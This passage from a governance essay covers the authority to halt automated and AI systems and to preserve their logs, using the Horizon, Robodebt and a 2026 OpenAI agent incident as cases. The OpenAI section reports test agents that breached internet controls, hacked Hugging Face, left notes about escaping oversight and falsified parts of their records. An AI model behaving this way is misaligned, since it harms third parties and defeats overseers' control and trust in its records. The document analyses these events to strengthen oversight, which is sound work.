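The people who can change a log, such as the engineer who approved an update, are often those with the most to lose from what it records. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to separate, append-only storage, where new entries can be added but nobody, including the system's administrators, can change old ones. Anyone who needs to correct a mistake adds a second entry that refers to the first.

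A hash chain makes tampering with a log detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept elsewhere. The supplier could email it to the office every night. To change the entry for day 14 on day 25 without being detected, an engineer would then have to alter the office's email archive as well.

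Agents make separate storage more important, because an attacker who takes over an agent could use it to erase the evidence of the attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found small falsified passages in about 7% of the agent records it evaluated.

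These protections cannot show that entries are accurate or that the system logged every decision. If the system records the wrong version number, the hash chain will preserve the wrong number. The office can check for missing entries by comparing the log with a source that the supplier does not control. If the payment system cancelled 61 payments on day 14 and the log contains 58 stops, three entries are missing.

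Somebody also has to be able to delete records, because data protection law does not allow an office to keep personal data forever. Deletion should follow a written schedule, and nobody who operates the system should be able to delete records early. Any deletion outside the schedule should need the consent of two people, one of them at the office, and leave an entry showing who deleted what and when. An authorised person must be able to halt scheduled deletions at once.

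### Securing records before and during a halt

Halting an AI system can destroy the evidence that justified the halt. Cutting the power erases any records that are still in working memory and not yet written to disk. Many cloud servers delete their local files on shutdown. Resetting an agent can clear its instructions and the record of its unfinished task. Replacing a faulty version 8.3 with version 8.2 may be a sensible repair, but it removes the software that an investigator would need to reproduce the error.

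Leaving a system running can also destroy its records. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. The recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, so it recorded over the whole incident.

Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed gives a complete account of what an organisation must preserve when it stops a system. The office therefore needs its own procedure, in this order:

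1. block the system's connection to the payment system;
2. tell the supplier to stop all scheduled deletion, including of backups and temporary files;
3. copy the logs, the settings, the current version and any unfinished claims;
4. shut the system down.

If the office cannot block the connection, it has to weigh the evidence against the harm the system does while the logs are copied. The faulty update wrongly stops about three payments an hour over an eight-hour day, so spending an hour copying logs does little harm, and the office can repay those claimants. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so it could not wait for logs to be copied. A system that can do damage that fast should continuously send its logs to separate storage, so that an operator can cut it off without warning and lose only the last few seconds of records.

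### How long to keep them

Storage is cheap for a system like the one in the example. If each claim comes with a megabyte of letters and forms, 1,000 claims a day produce about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. The log entries alone would take up less than one gigabyte. The larger cost is staff time to search the records and remove other people's details before releasing them.

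Privacy is the stronger reason to delete logs. A complete agent log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of its access rights, which makes it attractive to thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points to encrypting individual fields, limiting access to particular purposes and managing how long records are kept. According to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC standard reserves long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. Outsiders may receive logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

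The benefits office could reconcile most of these aims by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It could keep the version, settings, figures, output and time for several years, with a code in place of the claimant's name. The letters would stay in her case file under its usual rules, and the log would contain only their hashes, so the office could later check that nobody had swapped a letter. Passwords and access keys should never enter the log. An exact income and date may identify somebody in a small town, so the coded entries would still be personal data and the office would have to restrict access to them too.

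Deleting a claimant's data from a hash chain would break the chain. One solution is to encrypt each claimant's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when the data is due for deletion. The entries become unreadable but stay in place, so the chain remains intact. Destroying a key too early loses the evidence, so any order to preserve the records must also cover the keys.

Logs have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to request them. If the office has to give 30 days' notice of a halt, the system makes 25 wrong decisions a day until it stops at the end of day 50, for a total of 1,250. If an investigator requests the logs on day 60, the supplier has already deleted those from days 1 to 30, which covered 750 of the wrong decisions.

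| Retention period | Wrong decisions without a log on day 60 | Days of logs left from before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 750 | 0 |
| 45 days | 375 | 0 |
| 60 days | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 0 | 30 |
| 180 days | 0 | 120 |
| 30 days, with a preservation notice at the end of day 20 | 0 | 10 |

Keeping records for 60 days would preserve every record of the fault but none from before the update, so the investigator could not compare the two versions' decisions. Keeping them for 90 days would add a month of earlier records for that comparison. The six months that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems would also give claimants more time to complain before the records are deleted.

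If the 750 logs are gone, the office can still decide those claims again from the letters in its files and repay the people it wronged. But it would struggle to prove that version 8.3 caused the errors, and it would need that proof to recover the money from its supplier.

A preservation notice at the end of day 20 would have saved the records of all 1,250 wrong decisions, because no log was 30 days old yet. The notice has to cover future logs too, since the fault continues for another 30 days, and the supplier must pass it on to any company that stores the logs. Suspending the system that day might have delayed 600 claims, while stopping the deletion would have used a little more storage and kept some personal data for longer than planned. The duty manager can therefore send the notice at the first suspicion of a fault, well before the evidence justifies suspending the system.

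## What happened when the powers were missing

The benefits office is invented, but public bodies and companies have had the same problem with real systems. In Britain, the Post Office spent years prosecuting hundreds of people using figures from an accounting program. In Australia, the government spent years using a faulty calculation to claim money back from benefit recipients. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice until a week after the attack had ended.

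The same questions apply to each case: who could have stopped the system, who held its records, who asked for them without success, how long the harm lasted, and who was held accountable for it.

### Horizon

Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of those branches. When Horizon recorded more money than was in the till, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and often also prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. But Horizon had faults that could show a shortfall when no money was missing. English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions, so the Post Office was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. It secured about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and other prosecutors' cases bring the total to more than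 900.

The Post Office could have stopped the harm on any day in those 15 years by suspending the use of Horizon as evidence against sub-postmasters. It did not need to switch the system off, which would have closed the branches. Courts could stop individual cases, but they heard each one separately and saw only the evidence the two sides presented. The government owned the Post Office, but ministers treated Horizon as a matter for the company.

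The Post Office could see transaction reports drawn from Horizon, but Fujitsu kept the audit data, a much fuller log that included the keys pressed at the counter. In 2012, a customer's bill payment failed because the connection dropped, and Horizon reversed the payment automatically. The reports available to the Post Office made it look as though the sub-postmaster had reversed it. A Post Office analyst needed a Fujitsu engineer to explain what had happened, and she warned that such reports could mislead a court.

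For much of the period, the contract allowed the Post Office 720 requests for audit data a year without extra charge, each covering a limited period at one branch. That was probably enough for the prosecutions, since about 700 convictions in 15 years is 47 a year, or about 15 requests for each, although the Post Office also needed the data for other disputes. Yet the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had often prosecuted people without obtaining the data.

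The sub-postmasters had no contract with Fujitsu and had to ask the Post Office for records. Since 2000, English criminal courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and that evidence was in records the defendants could not get. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. He represented himself when the Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a civil court ordered him to repay about £26,000 and pay £321,000 in legal costs.

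Before her trial in October 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults and received some audit data. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a report about a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 to investigate Horizon. It then refused to give them its full prosecution files and ended their contract in 2015. In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that the Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had known about bugs in Horizon and had not told the courts. A few weeks later he wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes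 of a meeting about Horizon's problems. The convicted sub-postmasters did not see his July 2013 warning until November 2020.

The records came out through a civil lawsuit by 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates. They asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office's lawyers first questioned whether the log existed and then called it a red herring, but the claimants eventually obtained it, along with many fault reports. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the first version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had already agreed to pay £57.75 million. Most of it went to legal and funding costs, leaving the claimants about £20,000 each.

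A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams has been able to compel evidence since June 2021. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. The volume dealt mainly with the harm people suffered and with compensation, and left individual responsibility for later.

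The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 parliament overturned most of the others by law. Taxpayers have paid more than £1 billion in compensation, and Fujitsu has accepted a moral duty to contribute. The Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, lost an honour. At the end of 2025, more than ten years after the last of these prosecutions, the police had several suspects but prosecutors had not charged anyone.

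### Robodebt

From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme compared the income people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not prove what they earned, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the next 13. Their income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and would send them a bill.

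Payslips would have settled what claimants had earned. The department had the legal power to obtain earnings records from employers and had often used it before, but it designed Robodebt to avoid using that power. It asked claimants for the records instead, sometimes for payslips from more than five years earlier. This saved staff time and let the department increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak.

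Ministers and two departments could have stopped Robodebt at any time. Social Services was responsible for the law and policy, while Human Services ran the scheme. In December 2014, before it began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. A briefing to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 said that the plan would need legislation, but the cabinet proposal said it would not. A Royal Commission later found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in a draft opinion that the averaging was unlawful, and Social Services never asked for a final version.

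Tribunals told the government the same thing. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside a debt because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. He and other members did the same in later cases, but decisions at that level were not published or binding in other cases. The department could have appealed, which might have led to a published ruling that was much harder to ignore. Instead, it accepted the decisions and kept sending out debts calculated in the same way.

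In 2019 two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled both debts, which made Masterton's case pointless before a judge could decide it, but Amato's continued. The solicitor-general, the government's senior barrister, advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way, and eight days later it conceded Amato's case. The scheme had run for about 40 months, including 32 after Carney's first decision.

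Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

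Ministers repeatedly refused to give a Senate committee the legal advice, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest. The Royal Commission, which had strong powers to compel evidence, obtained the documents after it began work in 2022. Its 2023 report called the scheme crude, cruel and illegal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in early 2017. The Ombudsman could require agencies to hand over documents but usually relied on cooperation, and could only recommend changes. According to the Royal Commission, the departments misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman mostly criticised the scheme's letters, website and help for claimants, and accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The government then cited the report in defence of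 the scheme.

The Royal Commission recommended that agency heads and their staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. The government put legislation to parliament to create this duty, which should make it riskier for officials to mislead the Ombudsman. But the Ombudsman's conclusions are still only recommendations, so the reform strengthens the power to obtain information but adds no authority to stop a scheme.

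In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The penalties for those still in the public service included fines and demotions, but the commission could not punish those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

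### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The third case took place in an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. Wijk and colleagues, who reviewed the incident, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off for the test. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. There was no deployer or contract, so OpenAI held both the power to stop the test and the records of it, while much of the harm fell on another company.

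OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates, and Hugging Face reported the cut-off on 13 July:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity in the test | Nothing, because staff on call thought it unnecessary |
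| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken it over | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder in its systems | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Nothing |
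| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the test, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face could protect only its own servers, and the agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal infrastructure until 19 July. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, 55 days after the first breach of its internet controls on 26 May and 23 days after the alert on 27 June. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI.

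OpenAI reported shutting down the family of research models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July, nine days after its first order to stop, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It says that in early July its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. It has since adopted the 30-minute pause rule and assigned owners for decisions to pause and restart, and it is building a tool to find and halt tests across the company. These changes suggest that in July responders had neither a clear rule nor an easy way to stop everything.

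### The requests for the logs

On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a formal notice to preserve every record of the incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that this included any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls. The letter warned of sanctions if the company failed to keep the records, according to Forkast. OpenAI had already copied the main message board on 20 July. The states also demanded that the company halt the tests until it could run them safely (MLex, 2026). The letter could warn OpenAI of its duty to preserve evidence, but the states needed a court to order a halt.

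Six days later 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. One question was at what point OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs. It referred the members to its presentation at a security conference, a blog post and several reports, including the outside review.

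Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident. He set a new deadline of 15 September. He had also asked Anthropic for the logs of its own recent security incidents, and Anthropic did not release them either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

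OpenAI had some reason not to publish the logs in full, because the message board contained working attack methods and stolen passwords, some of them belonging to innocent companies and people. But it could still have let congressional investigators read the logs in confidence.

In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent 16 questions of his own, with a deadline of 1 October. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that OpenAI had by then published its own account of the incident, so the useful questions were who had authorised the restart in July and what the team that noticed the agent in May had done about it. His subcommittee's hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue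 AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. They will then be able to subpoena the records that OpenAI could decline to give Casar, a Democrat, in August.

### The outside review

OpenAI let three outsiders see a large part of the logs. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their review is the best independent evidence about the incident.

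OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of which the company had added. They concerned the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers were therefore not asked why people at OpenAI had not stopped the tests earlier, which is the question most relevant to stop authority.

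OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the first signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure up to 19 July.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask the company for data. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, whether the agent had touched the main message board. The reviewers traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This was a good check because it did not depend on OpenAI's description of the data.

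OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the review. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. In return, the reviewers could state publicly whether a removal mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so, which lets readers know roughly where important material is missing but not what it was.

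Two other limits are harder to judge. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the work. They also say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

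Casar complained that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was not public release. He is right, but the review still revealed facts that OpenAI had not disclosed, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI as forthcoming, but the review depended on its invitation, and another company could refuse to give one.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

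State officials did not need an invitation to investigate. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, and California issued one at the start of October. That week, Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI laboratories. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena.

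California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI has made only 27 of them public, according to the complaint as reported in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The figure of more than 80 is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed attacks on other organisations.

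The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company learned that it had lost control. California says OpenAI claims to have learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. Anyone who obtained the internal records could easily check which account is correct.

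OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards as evidence of openness (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, impose penalties and take away profits. Florida has gone further and asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. No court had ruled on California's allegations when reports of the lawsuit appeared.

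### The cases compared

| | Horizon | Robodebt | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | The Post Office, or a court in a single case | Ministers and two departments | OpenAI, while Hugging Face could protect only its own systems |
| Who held the key records | Fujitsu | The departments had the legal advice, employers the earnings records | OpenAI |
| Who asked without success | Sub-postmasters, their lawyers, Second Sight | Senators | Members of Congress and, by its own account, California |
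| How long it lasted | About 15 years of prosecutions | About 40 months | 55 days from the first internet breach to the halt, including about three inside Hugging Face |
| Who answered for it | Taxpayers paid, and prosecutors had charged nobody by the end of 2025 | Taxpayers paid, and 12 officials had breached the code of conduct | California is suing OpenAI |

Halting the system would have caused little disruption in any of the three cases. The Post Office could have kept Horizon for its accounts and stopped using it in court. The Australian government could have gone back to asking employers about earnings. No customer was waiting for the result of OpenAI's test. Disruption such as the delayed claims that make the benefits office hesitate therefore explains little of the delay in halting these systems.

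In the Horizon case, the supplier held the records and its customer had a limited right to them. The Australian departments already had the most important document, their own lawyers' advice, but outsiders could not see it. OpenAI held all the records, and nobody else had a right to any of them without a subpoena or a lawsuit. A contract with better access terms might have helped in the Horizon case, but would not have helped in the other two.

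Nobody asked the people who first noticed each fault to decide whether to stop the system. Sub-postmasters knew their tills were not short, and claimants knew what they had earned. At OpenAI, the team that saw the agent on the message board in May and the staff who answered the alert in June each noticed part of the problem weeks before the company's leaders understood it.

### Would the powers have made any difference?

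A sceptic could say that better powers would have changed little, because the people in charge did not want to know and would probably have ignored stronger warnings too. The Post Office could request audit data and often didn't. In 2013 it received a warning from its own barrister and kept it from the people it had convicted. The Australian departments had legal advice against Robodebt before it started, and Social Services left a later opinion in draft. Even the Ombudsman, who could demand documents, accepted the departments' assurances.

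The objection is strong against giving more powers to the people who already run the system, but much weaker when someone else holds the powers. The sub-postmasters won their case once a court made the Post Office disclose Fujitsu's error records. Robodebt continued through two and a half years of non-binding tribunal decisions, but the government dropped it about five months after Amato went to the Federal Court, when it faced a judgment that would have applied to everyone. Hugging Face blocked access to its own servers without having to persuade OpenAI first.

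These examples favour outside powers partly because the public learns about a scandal like Horizon only when somebody eventually gets the records. Cases where outsiders failed completely are therefore missing from the comparison. Outside powers were also slow. The lawsuit over Horizon ended four years after the last prosecution.

If the Post Office had been required to give the defence the full audit data in every prosecution, its managers' wish not to look would have mattered less. Its yearly allowance of requests would probably have covered the cost. But Misra's lawyers did receive some of the data, and she still went to prison. They lacked the bug reports, which would have shown them what to look for, so the rule would also have needed to cover Fujitsu's records of known faults.

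The objection fits OpenAI least well. Its staff investigated the alerts, but at least in June they misjudged what they found. California alleges that a culture of putting growth before safety explains the failure, which OpenAI disputes, but unclear authority and a plain mistake could have caused the same delay. Someone required to halt the tests on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the halt had lasted. The company paused testing on 5 July and restarted two days later without understanding why the agents kept looking for ways out. Strict conditions for restarting would probably have helped more than an earlier halt.

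## Why these powers are so often left unestablished

Horizon, Robodebt and the attack on Hugging Face became well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often organisations lack the power to stop a system or see its records. Larger counts exist for the power to stop a system, but there is less evidence on access to records.

### How often nobody stops a harmful system

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop his coding instructions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400.

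The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
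| A stop was possible, but the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges allowed its continued use. His example of missing technology is a security robot that ran into a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016 because it could not detect the hazard in time.

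"Missing authority" here includes cases where the operator could have switched off its own system but nobody could require it to. The models disagreed about whether to count such a stop as available or missing in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against his own argument.

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement is chance, since two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had publicly registered beforehand and his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models agreed and changed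 the coding of five, so the two models evidently can make the same mistake.

The share of cases that lacked authority rather than technology depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
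| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The benefits system causes economic harm and decides one claim at a time, so it resembles the cases where authority was missing. If the office replaced it with an agent that worked through many steps unsupervised, the office would be more likely to have no working way to stop the agent. This comparison was not part of Perez's registered plan, and it includes only 35 agentic cases. "Physical harm" is also a broad label. In 18 of the 51 physical cases that lacked technology, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or resulted from medical advice.

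The figure of 506 also depends on one coding rule. Perez instructed both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a gap in authority. He reasoned that the main things missing were a legal duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. But he also accepts in the instructions that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher could call the gap technical.

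He tested part of the rule's effect by reversing all 78 disagreements it had settled, which lowers the share of cases that lacked authority from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on where those cases go. This understates the rule's effect, because the models also applied it in cases where they agreed. A word search found that both models' explanations mention the rule in 249 of the 506 cases classified as lacking authority. If all 249 counted as technical, 257 of the 632 cases, or 41%, would lack authority. If they were left out, the share would be 257 of 383, or 67%. Authority is therefore the most common missing piece for harms other than deepfakes, but whether it is the most common overall depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

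The database covers reported harms, and a quick stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news, so its data don't show that people fail to stop 80% of faulty AI systems.

### What people inside organisations know

ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems (ISACA, *The AI Security Gap*, 2026). ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

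The respondents were individual professionals rather than a random sample of organisations, so a privacy officer who does not know how to halt a system may work with an engineer who does. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits when organisations feel unprepared. Even so, one would expect auditors and security staff to take part in testing a shutdown process, and many of them could not say whether one existed.

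Senior managers are much more confident. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 65% of 1,754 business and government leaders said they could immediately halt an AI agent or revoke its access. ISACA asked about halting a whole system, which is harder than cutting off one agent. The leaders may also have been expressing confidence in controls they had never used. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security products, 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the application offline, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

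The most likely explanation is that many organisations could disconnect a system if they had to, but few have tried. These surveys measure ability more than authority. In its closest question to authority, ISACA asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, though that person may not have the right to stop the system. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know.

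### The thinner evidence on records

Nobody seems to have studied refused requests for AI records on the scale of Perez's incident study. The closest is Brauneis and Goodman's 2018 account of 42 public records requests, which concerned only six programs. Most later evidence is about whether organisations can read their own records.

A useful comparison comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They examined 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

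| Feature | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented stop, although the agent acts autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of its reasoning, without a detailed record | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Developers documented a way to stop the product twice as often as a detailed record of its activity. But the researchers relied on public information and did not test the products, and only four of the companies gave substantive comments when invited to correct the entries, so undocumented features may still exist. The index also covers what a product shows its user, not what a regulator or an injured person can obtain.

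Surveys suggest that many organisations would struggle to reconstruct what their AI systems did. In the ISACA poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Among 681 European respondents, the figure was 42%, and only 11% were completely confident (ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026)). Salt Labs found that 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace everything their agents did from instruction to outcome, and that more than six in ten would need hours or days to work out what one agent had done the day before. In a Harris Poll survey of British chief information officers for Dataiku, 49% could produce an audit trail explaining an AI system's actions, according to TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. Salt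 and Dataiku both sell products for managing the problems their surveys describe.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) calls public agent software "audit-blind" by default, based on an automated scan of six open-source projects. The scan is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests, because about 64% of its findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. This is a security weakness, but it is little indication of whether the software keeps logs.

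### Six explanations and three cases

The table compares six common explanations with the cases in the previous section. The last column separates what documents, counts or cases show directly from what is only likely given the incentives.

| Explanation | Horizon | Robodebt | OpenAI's agents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules concentrate on approval before use | No | No | Partly | Direct for the rules, inferred for their effect |
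| Control is split between firms | Yes | No | No | Direct |
| Stopping has a visible cost | Little disruption | Little disruption | Little disruption | Direct for unused powers, inferred for missing ones |
| Records can be used against their keeper | Yes | Yes | Partly | Direct for refusals, inferred for missing records |
| Whoever must act judges its own trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Lawmakers act after a disaster and otherwise delay | Yes | Yes | Bills only | Direct for timing, inferred for motive |

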